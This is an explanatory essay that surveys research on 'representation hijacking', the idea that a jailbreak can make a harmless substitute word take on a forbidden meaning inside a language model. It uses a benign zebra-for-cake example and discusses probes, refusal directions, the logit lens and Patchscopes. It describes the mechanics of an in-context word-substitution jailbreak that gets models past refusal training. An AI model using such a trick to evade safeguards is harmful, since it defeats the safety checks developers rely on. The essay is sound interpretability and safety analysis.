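# Representation hijacking: whether a jailbreak can change what a word means inside a language model

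## What representation hijacking means and how a model represents a word

Representation hijacking is a hypothesis about why some jailbreaks work. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. According to the hypothesis, the prompt changes how the model represents a concept internally, so the model answers a harmful request that it would refuse if the request were worded plainly.

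*In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless version of the effect. The researchers gave ChatGPT several sentences about bakeries and birthdays, with "zebra" in place of "cake", and then asked how to make a zebra. ChatGPT gave a recipe with flour, sugar and eggs, baked for 35 to 40 minutes. It kept using "zebra" to the end of the recipe, which said to let the zebra cool before slicing it.

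It is unclear what happened inside the model. The internal representation of "zebra" may have turned into that of "cake", or a text full of ovens and frosting may simply have made a recipe the most likely continuation. The recipe fits both explanations, but it alternates vanilla and chocolate batter to make stripes, which is evidence against a clean swap. Some of the ordinary meaning of "zebra" probably survived. Zebra cake is also a real cake, so the training data very likely contained recipes with the two words side by side. Outsiders cannot inspect ChatGPT's internals, so this example is evidence only about behaviour.

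### Tokens, layers and hidden states

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the prediction again, so a recipe is written one token at a time. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, while a twelve-word German title in the textbook splits into 27 tokens. For simplicity, the examples below treat "zebra" and "cake" as one token each.

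The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The embedding of "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about a river or money. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more, and each layer produces a new list of the same length for every token. A token's hidden state is its list after a given layer. A hidden state had 512 numbers in the original 2017 transformer, the design behind today's language models, and usually has thousands in current models.

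Context enters through attention. To update a token, a layer takes a weighted sum over that token and all the tokens before it. In the simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin give first,

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the current state of token $j$ and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to one. The weight is large where the two tokens match. In the full version the layer computes a "query" from token $i$ and a "key" from token $j$, multiplies them together number by number and adds up the products to get the match, and then sums a third quantity, the "value" of each token. Training sets the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. In the textbook's sentence about a walk along a pond and the trees on its bank, such a match can let "bank" draw heavily on "pond".

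The layer then adds the result to the token's existing state. To see why this matters, suppose each state has only two numbers, the first for "animal" and the second for "dessert". "Zebra" starts at (1, 0), and "baked", a little earlier in the sentence, is at (0, 1). If attention gives "baked" a weight of 0.8 and "zebra" itself 0.2, the first layer adds (0.2, 0.8), which moves "zebra" to (1.2, 0.8). If "baked" stays the same and the second layer uses the same weights, that layer adds (0.24, 0.96), which moves "zebra" to (1.44, 1.76). The dessert number is now larger than the animal number, though the animal number has also grown. Real layers can subtract as well as add, so a model can erase an old meaning, but its design doesn't force it to.

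Ordinary ambiguous words, such as "bank", show the same gradual change. *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (2024) describes two uses of such a word as having equal representations just after the embedding step and growing less alike as the transformer alters them. It is therefore normal for one spelling to have two quite different hidden states.

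These models work from left to right, with attention reaching only backwards, so a "zebra" that comes before any mention of frosting cannot draw on it. The hypothesis is mostly about the "zebra" in the final request, which can draw on everything before it, including the ovens, the frosting and the earlier zebras, whose hidden states by then contain some information about baking.

### Learning from context

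The sentences in the prompt were enough to make ChatGPT treat zebras as cakes, without any retraining. This is an example of in-context learning, which Jurafsky and Martin define as learning that improves a model's performance without updating its parameters, the numbers fixed by training. Only the context changes, and with it the activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes the text.

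*Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* (2025) concludes that when a model learns from its prompt, only its representations can change, because its weights stay fixed. One part of the hijacking hypothesis is therefore true almost by definition. The hidden state of "zebra" after fifteen sentences about baking must differ from its hidden state after fifteen sentences about the savannah, so showing that they differ establishes very little. The contested claim is that the hidden state of "zebra" moves toward that of "cake".

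The best reason to think such a change is possible comes from an experiment that involved no jailbreak. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, asked whether a model's representation of "strawberry" moves away from the fruit when someone describes a new product with that name. To test the general question, they assigned familiar words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" to arbitrary places on a grid or a ring, and gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences that followed the connections between neighbouring words. The model had to continue each sequence with a neighbour of the last word. The researchers then averaged the hidden states for each word and compared the positions of the averages.

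With enough context the averages took on the shape of the grid or the ring. In the early layers the old meanings still showed. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" lay near each other at layer 6, as two fruits might, and at nearly opposite points by layer 26, where the ring had put them. Park and colleagues also measured the effect without relying on pictures, with a quantity from graph theory, the Dirichlet energy:

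$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average hidden state of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the two words are neighbours on the graph and 0 otherwise. The sum is small when neighbours have hidden states that are close together. It fell as the context grew, and was lowest shortly before the model's accuracy at the task began to rise steeply. Giving every word the same hidden state would also make the sum small, but the pictures show that this did not happen. The result still held, though with more noise, after the researchers standardised the numbers.

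A variant with the days of the week is more relevant to the zebra case, because the days already had a strong order. Park and colleagues arranged the days around a ring in a shuffled order. The usual weekly circle remained in the two dimensions along which the hidden states varied most, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth. The model still did well at the task once it had enough context. So a model can answer according to a meaning given in the prompt while still representing the old meaning more strongly.

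This does not by itself show representation hijacking. A word's position on a ring carries less information than its meaning, and the sequences were long and regular. A change in a hidden state also does not guarantee a change in the answer. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found such representations "largely inert", meaning they were present but of little use for the task.

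### Directions and probes

A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers, so saying that it has moved "toward cake" or "looks harmful" requires a way to measure meaning in those numbers. Researchers usually treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a property as a direction in that space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses furriness as an example. If the point lies far along the furriness direction, the model at that layer represents the input as strongly involving fur. The points for different cats end up in the same region because they lie far along many of the same directions.

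Early evidence that models represent properties as directions came from word arithmetic, in which the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the idea, that every property a network uses has its own direction, from a weak one, that some do. Counterexamples such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle, have refuted the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, and finding a direction for one property in one model provides little evidence about other properties or models. Researchers therefore need to test whether harmfulness has a direction in each model and layer, using a stated set of prompts.

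Researchers commonly look for such a direction with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a property from hidden states. They collect hidden states from prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out near 1 for the first group and near 0 for the second. (The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.) The vector $w$ then points in the direction of increasing harmfulness, as far as this probe can tell. *NeuroBreak* (2025) reports a probe of exactly this form, with 3,600 prompts for training and 400 for checking. Its accuracy was 76% at the lowest, in the shallow layers, and 93% at best, in later ones. Harmfulness was easier to read deeper in the model, at least on prompts like these.

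A probe can miss information that a model represents in a different form from the one the probe tests for. Lee and colleagues describe a small network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone had an accuracy of only 62 to 75%. When researchers instead probed for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, linear probes reached 99%. Similarly, a harmfulness probe that finds nothing in the hidden state of "zebra" may be missing information that is there in another form. If the probe does find something, that shows the information can be decoded, but not that the model acts on it.

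### Refusal training

A model trained only to predict text will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one, so developers train it further. In instruction tuning, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, developers continue training the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. To teach it to refuse dangerous requests, they combine the same kind of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others.

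Training adjusts the model's parameters rather than giving it a list of forbidden words. Whether the model refuses a prompt depends on the hidden states those parameters produce from it, and earlier work found that a single direction in those states often governs refusal. Since context changes hidden states, it might well switch refusal off, and representation hijacking is one proposal for how this could happen.

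### The two forms of the hypothesis

As a harmless example, suppose developers have trained a model to refuse to give cake recipes. Someone who wants a recipe can hope for either of two things to happen inside the model.

In the first case, the request names a zebra after the baking sentences. In the early layers, the hidden state of "zebra" resembles its state in an ordinary sentence about zebras. Through the later layers it gradually moves closer to the state "cake" would have had in the same place, and the model uses that meaning to write the recipe without refusing. This is the published form of the hypothesis, in which a harmless word takes on a harmful meaning. The shift, the model's use of the new meaning and the lack of a refusal are separate claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold. The cake and zebra pair can test the first two but not the third, since no real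 model refuses to discuss cake.

Itay Yona, Amir Sarid, Michael Karasik and Yossi Gandelsman introduced the term "representation hijacking" in December 2025, together with an attack that lets a harmless word stand in for a harmful one. As evidence, they turned hidden states back into words and got the harmless word in early layers and the harmful one in later layers. They suspect that refusal depends mostly on the early layers, before the new meaning has formed, but they also consider a mixed state that keeps enough of the old meaning to prevent refusal. The abstract of the first version calls the change a "semantic overwrite", while the version published in July 2026 in the proceedings of the computational linguistics conference ACL calls it a "semantic shift". The second term is safer because an overwritten word would have lost its old meaning, and neither the striped cake example nor the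 days of the week example suggests that the old meaning has to disappear.

In the second case, a harmful term or request comes to look harmless. The request openly asks for a cake, but something else in the input moves its hidden state toward those of permitted requests, so the refusal mechanism treats it like a question about bread.

The clearest demonstration that such a move is possible does not use wording at all. *Steering Externalities* (2026) concerns steering, in which a developer adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs, for instance to make it more compliant. The effect on a harmfulness score follows from the formula for the probe. Adding $\alpha v$ to the hidden state $h$ gives

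$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

so the score changes by $\alpha\,(w \cdot v)$. If that quantity is negative and large enough, a harmful request crosses the boundary into the region of harmless ones. Under the compliance steering a substantial fraction did cross, and the model encoded them as "more harmless". But a developer who adds a vector can push a hidden state anywhere. Whether a user's words can push it the same way is a separate question.

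Inputs do at least move hidden states in related ways. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) studied a model that takes both images and text. It measured how far an image moves a request from the state in which the model refuses to one in which a jailbreak succeeds, and found that this distance was closely associated with jailbreaks. A request that leaves the refusal state doesn't necessarily look harmless to the model, which might represent it as harmful and answer anyway. Jailbreaks also may not all move hidden states in the same way. *TERM* (2026) shows two-dimensional plots of the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in which jailbreak prompts overlap with harmless ones but are scattered over several regions, with no area common to all. Such plots distort distances, and the paper treats them only as illustration.

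The two forms would change a harmfulness probe's score in opposite directions. If the first is right, the score at the substitute word should rise from layer to layer as the harmful meaning forms. If the second is right, an openly worded request should score lower with the surrounding text than without it. Both could hold within a single prompt if the representation of "zebra" carried the meaning of the forbidden cake while that of the request's last token, from which the model starts its answer, lay among the representations of harmless requests.

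A low score is harder to interpret. It suggests that the context has hidden the harm if the request is openly worded, but if the request is about zebras, it may mean only that the model never came to read "zebras" as "cake", so there was nothing to hide.

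## Four explanations of the same behaviour and what each predicts

Suppose again that developers have trained a model to refuse cake recipes, and that it gives one when a user asks how to make a zebra. To refuse that request for the right reason, the model would have to identify what the user wants, judge that it is forbidden, and then decline. The explanations disagree about which step failed.

### Identifying, judging and refusing

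A model's refusals can change while its judgement of harm stays much the same. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The model's refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, but its judgements of right and wrong hardly changed, and a probe could still read moral content from its hidden states with perfect accuracy. Judging a scenario immoral may differ from judging a request harmful, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a similar separation for harmfulness. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm.

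A refusal is also poor evidence that the earlier steps took place. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that take images and text, scores recognition and refusal separately, and calls a refusal "blind" when the model declines without any sign that it understood why. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones on similar themes in ordinary text, but 99% of both in a disguised spelling. The model may still have represented which requests were harmful without using that information, or it may no longer have distinguished between them. Zhang and colleagues tried to explain the result with probes but withdrew the attempt.

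### Where each explanation puts the failure

Under the misreading explanation, the model fails to identify the request. It never represents "the user wants a cake" as a whole. It might take "zebra" literally, or it might respond to the ovens and frosting separately and write text that usually follows them. Either way, it hasn't identified a forbidden request to evaluate.

In harmfulness suppression, the model identifies the cake but judges the request to be permitted, because the rest of the prompt has moved its hidden state toward those of harmless requests. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) was an early proposal of this explanation. It tested its harmfulness direction by adding it to harmless questions, which the model then refused. Adding a refusal direction would also have caused refusals, so the test couldn't distinguish a failure to judge the request harmful from a failure to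 refuse it. In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues argue for suppression across seven jailbreak methods and five models. They count a jailbreak as having deceived the model if their probe labels the model's hidden state safe. But the probe can be wrong when the model isn't, for instance because a prompt is unlike those used to train the probe.

Recognition without refusal puts the failure at the last step: the model identifies the cake, judges it forbidden and gives the recipe anyway. Something like this happens without any jailbreak. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages, to find out why such models refuse harmful requests in English but answer them in other languages. The model represented harm along nearly the same direction in English and the Indian languages (the cosine similarity was about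 0.9, where 1 means identical). Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detected the harm and failed later. But the harm signal was clearly weaker in the Indian languages, and strengthening it restored refusal in about two thirds of the cases where the model had complied, so this isn't a pure case of recognition without refusal.

Remapping is a different kind of explanation because it concerns how identification succeeds. "Zebra" comes to mean "cake" inside the model, and the model uses that meaning. But the model should then refuse, as it would if the request said "cake", so remapping needs a further explanation of why it doesn't. Yona and colleagues write that the reason is "not clear" and offer two possibilities.

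### Why remapping might not trigger refusal

On the timing account, the new meaning forms after the model has settled whether to refuse. If the model settles this at layer $r$, and "zebra" first means mostly "cake" at layer $m$, the account requires $m > r$. Yona and colleagues compare this to a software bug in which a file changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. They base the idea on one small Llama model, in which the decoded meaning changed after the layer where the refusal direction works best.

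Some evidence from another model fits this. Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harm signal in Sarvam-30B, one of its 19 layers at a time, on requests the model had answered when it should have refused. This restored refusal in 93% of cases at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. A harm signal that appears late therefore has much less effect, at least in this model.

Other results make a single early check less plausible. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compared three forms of the same prompts. A simple classifier could tell the forms apart as early as layer 1, but the hidden states separated refused prompts from answered ones well only from layer 31, and best at layers 50 to 55. *Refusal is redundantly distributed, not localized*, a replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, found that no single layer was necessary for refusal. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found that the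 average harm signal of harmful prompts keeps growing from layer 8 to layer 32. Late growth in the harm signal is therefore normal and can't by itself explain why the zebra request gets through.

The timing account also has to explain why the model doesn't stop partway through its answer. A few lines into the recipe, the context contains "flour" and "frosting" as ordinary words, with their usual meanings from the first layer on, so the model could still stop. *HARC* (2026) suggests why it might not. In two of the three jailbreaks it describes, the harmfulness and refusal signals came back strongly once the model was answering, but too late to change the course set by the prompt.

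On the mixture account, timing doesn't matter, because the old and new meanings coexist and the harmful part is too weak to trigger refusal. In a simplified form, the hidden state of "zebra" is

$$h = (1-\lambda)\,z + \lambda\,c$$

where $z$ is the state of an ordinary "zebra", $c$ is the state "cake" would have in the same place, and $\lambda$ is the share of the new meaning. Suppose $z$ scores 0 along the refusal direction and $c$ scores 1. The score of $h$ is then $\lambda$. If the model refuses at 0.7 but needs only 0.4 to write a cake recipe, a share of 0.5 produces the recipe and no refusal. These numbers are invented, but the account does need the threshold for using the meaning to be lower than the threshold for refusing, and nothing guarantees that.

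In support, Yona and colleagues point out that larger models refused more often when the context gave more examples of the new usage, as they would if the harmful share had crossed the threshold. The timing account can explain this too, since more context might make the new meaning form early enough to affect whether the model refuses.

An experiment with harmless prompts suggests a way to test the timing explanation. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) gave models phrases such as "the spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete this phrase, a model must retrieve "John Lennon" and then "Yoko Ono", and it sometimes fails even though it can retrieve each fact separately. Biran and colleagues suspected that the first name had emerged too late for the remaining layers to look up the second. In four of their six models, it did emerge later on average in the failed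 cases, but in the other two it emerged slightly earlier. They then copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and ran the model from there. For up to 66% of the failures, some choice of layers produced the right answer. The same operation on "zebra" would give the early layers a state that already meant "cake". If the timing explanation is right, the model should then refuse.

A refusal would not distinguish the timing account from the mixture account, however. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that putting late states back helps because it strengthens a weak memory, and the mixture account could similarly attribute a restored refusal to a larger share of "cake". A better test would strengthen the "cake" part only in layers after the supposed check. The mixture account, unlike the timing account, predicts a refusal in that case.

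### Two failures of safety training

Both accounts are versions of an older idea. In 2023 Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two ways in which safety training fails. The first is mismatched generalization, a term that Zhang and colleagues also use, in which safety training doesn't cover some kind of input that the model can still understand. For example, the safety training may have included thousands of requests for cakes but none that called cakes by another name, while general training taught the model to follow invented names. The second is competing objectives, in which safety conflicts with something else the model has learned to do, such as following instructions, and the model does that instead.

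Competing objectives is closest to recognition without refusal, since a model can represent a cake as forbidden and still follow the instruction. Mismatched generalization fits remapping most naturally, but it is also compatible with the other explanations. Gaps in training could produce harmfulness suppression, or recognition without refusal if the model never learned to refuse when it detects harm in unusual wording. Misreading also fits loosely, if "understand" means only that the model can produce a sensible continuation. Wei and colleagues' categories describe what went wrong in training, so researchers can agree on them and still disagree about the hidden states.

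### Predictions

The table compares the zebra request with a plain request for a cake, which the model refuses. "Component" means the part of a hidden state that lies along one direction.

| Explanation | Is "cake" decodable? | Harmfulness probe | Refusal direction | Activation patching | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remapping | Yes, from "zebra" in later layers | High only in later layers (timing) or middling (mixture) | Too weak, or active too late | Putting an ordinary "zebra" state into the request removes the cake recipe | Correct recipe, perhaps with traces of zebra |
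| Misreading | Not as the thing requested, though baking cues may be | Low throughout | Low | Putting an ordinary "zebra" state into the request changes little | Text about zebras, or a recipe pieced together from the context |
| Recognition without refusal | Yes | High, as for the plain request | Low | Copying the harmfulness component from the plain request changes little | Correct recipe, possibly with a warning |
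| Harmfulness suppression | Yes | Low, as for permitted requests | Low | Copying the harmfulness component from the plain request restores refusal | Correct recipe, with no sign of concern |

The refusal direction does little to separate the explanations, because all of them account for why the model didn't refuse. For the same reason, copying the refusal component from the plain request should bring refusal back in every row. The harmfulness probe is more useful, since only recognition without refusal predicts a high score throughout. If the score is low, misreading and suppression predict different results for whether "cake" can be decoded as the thing requested. Testing remapping also requires the patching result, since a decodable "cake" might have no effect on the model's response.

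A model's answers are easier to collect than other evidence, but harder to interpret. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) sorts harmful answers by whether they openly acknowledge the harm, and warns that this label does not show whether the model recognised the harm internally. A recipe that opens with "cakes are not allowed, but" would be good evidence of recognition, while a recipe without such a remark would be consistent with any of the four explanations.

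A correct cake recipe rules out the simplest form of misreading, in which the model takes "zebra" to mean only the animal. In that case it would have written about animals or replied that nobody can make a zebra. It could not have produced flour, sugar and a baking time, so information about cakes must have reached the answer by some route.

That route may have been the baking cues alone, so the recipe doesn't rule out the weaker form of misreading. That explanation becomes less plausible as the answer gets more specific, because general baking cues don't determine which baked good the user wants.

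### Which explanations can be true together

Remapping is compatible with both recognition without refusal and harmfulness suppression, since it concerns an earlier step. The timing account leads to recognition without refusal if the later layers classify the cake as forbidden after the model is already set to answer. The mixture account is closer to suppression, because the harm signal is present but weaker than in a plain request. The cause is different, though. In a mixture, the old meaning of "zebra" weakens the harm signal, while in suppression the model could represent the cake at full strength and still classify it as harmless.

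If misreading explains the model's response to a request, none of the other three explanations can apply to that request, because they all require the model to have identified the cake. Recognition without refusal and suppression can both apply to the same request, but not at the same token and layer.

Different jailbreaks may work in different ways. In the prompts that *HARC* analysed, one jailbreak lowered the refusal signal and left harmfulness intact, and another lowered both. A third lowered harmfulness while the refusal direction was active, which doesn't match any row of the table and suggests that refusal depends on more than that direction. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) look for a separate explanation of each successful prompt, since even one method may work differently for different kinds of request.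 If they are right, averaging across prompts can mislead. For example, if the model fully remaps "zebra" in half the prompts and misreads it in the other half, the average hidden state would look like a mixture of zebra and cake, even though no single prompt produced that mixture.

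## What decoded hidden states show

If remapping is correct, decoding the hidden state of "zebra" in the recipe request should give "zebra" in the early layers and "cake" in the later ones. Yona and colleagues found this pattern with two decoding methods, the logit lens and Patchscopes, though on different models. Their results are the main direct evidence for representation hijacking. However, the two methods often decode the word the model expects next rather than the meaning of the current word, which could weaken this evidence.

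### The logit lens

A language model normally produces words only after its last layer. It multiplies the last hidden state by a large table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist applied the same step to hidden states from the middle of the model. For the hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, the logit lens computes

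$$p_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i^{\ell})\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its output step, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

To use the lens on "zebra", a researcher runs the model on the baking sentences and the request, records the hidden state of the last "zebra" after each layer, and applies the formula to each state. This gives a ranked list of words for each layer. The method needs no training and no second prompt.

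The two-number model from earlier shows how the top word can change. In that model, the state of "zebra" went from (1, 0) to (1.2, 0.8) and then to (1.44, 1.76). Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, with the first number as the score for "zebra" and the second as the score for "cake". Without the rescaling, the probability of "cake" is 27% at the start, 40% after one layer and 58% after two. The top word switches to "cake" even though the state still contains the old meaning.

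In a real model, the output step predicts the next token, so the last hidden state of "zebra" has to produce whatever follows "zebra". When nostalgebraist looked at the middle layers of GPT-2, they mostly contained guesses about the next token, which improved from layer to layer. They "almost never look like the input". A later addition to the post noted that some input tokens kept a fairly high rank, including "plasma" at its first appearance in a text. Even so, a reading of "cake" at "zebra" would usually mean that the model expects "cake" to come next.

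### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use the model itself to put a hidden state into words. They take the state out of one prompt, insert it into a second prompt and let the model continue from there:

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

The state on the right comes from token $i$ after layer $\ell$ in the first prompt. It replaces the state on the left, at token $i^*$ and layer $\ell^*$ of the second prompt. The function $f$ can convert states between two models. If the same model runs both prompts and no conversion is needed, $f$ leaves the state unchanged.

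The second prompt determines what the model is asked to read out. Yona and colleagues used a list in which each item is followed by itself, "cat->cat; 1124->1124; hello->hello; ?->". Before the first layer, they replaced the question mark's state with the state they wanted to decode. To continue the pattern, the model has to repeat whatever stands in the question mark's place.

With a suitable second prompt, Patchscopes can show how a meaning forms across a model's layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt that asks for short descriptions and inserted the state of the last token in "Diana, Princess of Wales", taken from different layers of the model Vicuna 13B. With states from the first two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. With a state from layer 4 it described a royal title, and with one from layer 6 it described Diana and included her years of birth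 and death. The same prompt would be a good test for "zebra", because a description of a striped animal is hard to confuse with one of a dessert.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the insertion can add information, so the inserted state may not have contained everything in the output. It must have contained something relevant, because the list of repeated words has nothing to do with baking and the model no longer has access to the first prompt. But the state might contain only loose cues, such as "oven", "birthday" and "something to slice", from which the remaining layers produce "cake". A model that had misread the request could have a state like that.

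In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether methods that decode hidden states into text reveal anything that the input text doesn't, using six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country has. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Patchscopes was right 38% of the time on average, while the same model was right 64% of the time when given the text and the question. They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from a single hidden state, and answers based on the reconstruction were about as accurate as Patchscopes on half of the tasks. So a hidden state can act as a rough copy of the prompt, which the model then uses to answer during decoding.

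Patchscopes can still be useful in the zebra case, where the question is which layers contain information from the context. As a baseline, a researcher could show the model the baking sentences and ask which word "zebra" replaces. If the model answers "cake", it can work out the substitution from the text, so decoding "cake" from a hidden state doesn't show that the model had already worked it out at that layer.

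### The published measurements

Yona and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, and reported the top word at selected layers for a single request. With the substitution in place, the original word appeared at the substitute's position from layer 55 onwards and at the preceding token, "a", from layer 40. In a harmless input with the same request, it appeared at neither position. The original word did not appear at other nearby tokens in either input, and they take this as a sign that the change is precise.

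For the quantitative part, they used Patchscopes on the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They put ten sentences containing the substitute word before each of 29 requests, then decoded the hidden state of that word in the request after every layer. On average, the probability of the substitute word was high in the early layers and then fell, while the probability of the original word began low and rose in the later layers. At layer 12, where intervening on the refusal direction is most effective in this model, the decoded word was still the substitute.

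From this they infer remapping and, more tentatively, the timing account. Both inferences go beyond the curves.

### A new meaning or an expected word

The decoded hidden state at "a" in "how to make a zebra" can't reflect the final "zebra", because the model hasn't processed that word yet. It has processed the earlier uses of "zebra", but it doesn't need them to predict "cake". After ten sentences about ovens and frosting, "cake" is a likely word to follow "how to make a".

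Other entries in the same results also look like next-word predictions. At the request's verb, the lens gave "a", the next word, in the later layers. At "a" in the harmless input it gave "simple", and at "the" it often gave "following". In one late layer of the run with the substitution, the reading at "a" briefly changed from the original word to what looks like the first letters of the substitute. The context had made the substitute likely there too.

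*Hacking Context Representation*, a post based on a conversation with Yona, reports that the researchers cut the prompt off before the substitute word and found that the model predicted the original word with high probability across many layers. The post concludes that the model already understood the request to be about the original word. But a model could predict the original word, "cake", and still interpret the substitute, "zebra", as the animal when it processes that word.

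An experiment on outputs shows that context can make a model expect a word without teaching it to give another word that meaning. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested 870 ordered word pairs on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They gave the model a sentence in which one word replaced another, such as "The letter eats crumbs" with "letter" in place of "mouse", and then an unfinished sentence about a cat chasing something small and gray. If the model had adopted the new usage, "letter" should have become more likely as the next word, but "mouse" rose by five percentage points and "letter" hardly changed. When an instruction stated outright that "letter" meant "mouse", the probability of "letter" went from 0% to 59%, so the test could detect a new meaning when the model used one. Yona and colleagues gave ten sentences per request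 in their Patchscopes measurement, which may be enough to teach a new meaning even if one sentence isn't. Still, the original word would become more likely even if the context had taught the model nothing about the substitute.

The layer 55 reading at the substitute word itself is better evidence. The original word didn't come next in the request, so the reading wasn't simply a correct prediction. Remapping would explain it, but so would attention carrying over the expectation that had formed at the previous token, "a", by layer 40.

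The model may also have expected a compound. After a page about baking, "how to make a zebra" could easily continue with "cake", since zebra cake exists, and many pairs of nouns can combine this way. The original word still ranked first at layer 75, five layers before the end, which favours this explanation because a hidden state that late should mostly reflect the next token. If the model had understood "zebra" as "cake" and was about to predict the rest of the sentence, another word should have replaced "cake" by then.

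When Yona and colleagues tried the logit lens on a smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the original word never appeared. At the substitute word, the lens gave "-shaped" in every layer from 18 to 29. In the zebra example, this would be "how to make a zebra-shaped", followed by some other noun. The model seems to have been treating the substitute word as a description of the thing to be made, not as its name.

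Making the substitute word plural would test the compound explanation. "Cake" follows naturally after "how to make a zebra" but is odd after "how to make several zebras". If "cake" still appeared in the decoded hidden states at "zebras", it would be harder to explain as the second half of "zebra cake".

### Drift towards the next word

Yona and colleagues acknowledge that Patchscopes has a similar problem. They write that its output mainly reflects the current token in the early layers and increasingly reflects the next one in later layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had introduced the list of repeated words to estimate the model's next-word prediction from its middle layers. In four models, it did this better than the logit lens from layer 10 upwards, and about as well in the first ten layers. They also found that facts about the current word were often harder to extract from the later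 layers, and suggest that the states there shift towards predicting the next token.

Hijacking is therefore not needed to explain why the decoded "zebra" fades in the later layers, since it would also fade in a sentence about the savannah. The rise of the original word does need explaining. If the decoded states had merely drifted towards the next token, the word that actually followed the substitute should have risen, unless the model expected the original word there. The rise is therefore evidence that context about the original word reached the substitute's hidden state, but it has the same two explanations as the logit lens reading.

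Yona and colleagues made two adjustments to get steadier scores. They ran the second prompt without inserting anything, recorded how likely it made each word, and compared the scores with this baseline. For a word $w$ at layer $\ell$, the normalised score is

$$r_w(\ell) = \frac{p_w(\ell)}{p_w^{\text{base}}}$$

where $p_w(\ell)$ is the word's probability with the state from layer $\ell$ inserted, and $p_w^{\text{base}}$ its probability without. The pattern remained. This answers the objection that the list of repeated words might favour one of the two words from the start. It doesn't answer the objection about drift, because the baseline is the same number at every layer and so can't remove a change between layers.

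The other adjustment was to add the word's probabilities at two places in the second prompt, the question mark and the arrow after it. At the arrow, the model should repeat the inserted word, while at the question mark it predicts what comes after that word. Adding the two may reduce noise, but plotting them separately would help distinguish what the inserted word means from what the model expects next. If the probability of "cake" rose mainly at the arrow, that would favour remapping.

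### Whether the original meaning is absent at layer 12

The timing account holds only if the new meaning is missing or too weak when the model determines whether to refuse. The substitute word dominates at layer 12, which weakly supports this account.

A hidden state can carry a small share of a new meaning that barely shows in the decoded probabilities. If "zebra" scores five points higher than "cake" and they are the only two options, softmax gives "cake" a probability of less than 1%. The cake part of the hidden state might still be strong enough for a later layer to use, or for a refusal mechanism to respond to.

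Decoding also works worst in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that rare tokens dominated the logit lens's early-layer predictions, and attributed this to the lens failing to decode those layers. Patchscopes does better on some early-layer questions, as the Diana example shows, but that example used a prompt asking for a description. The prompt that lists repeated words calls for a word's embedding in the question mark's place. An early state of "zebra" is still close to that word's embedding, so the model will tend to repeat "zebra" whatever else the state contains.

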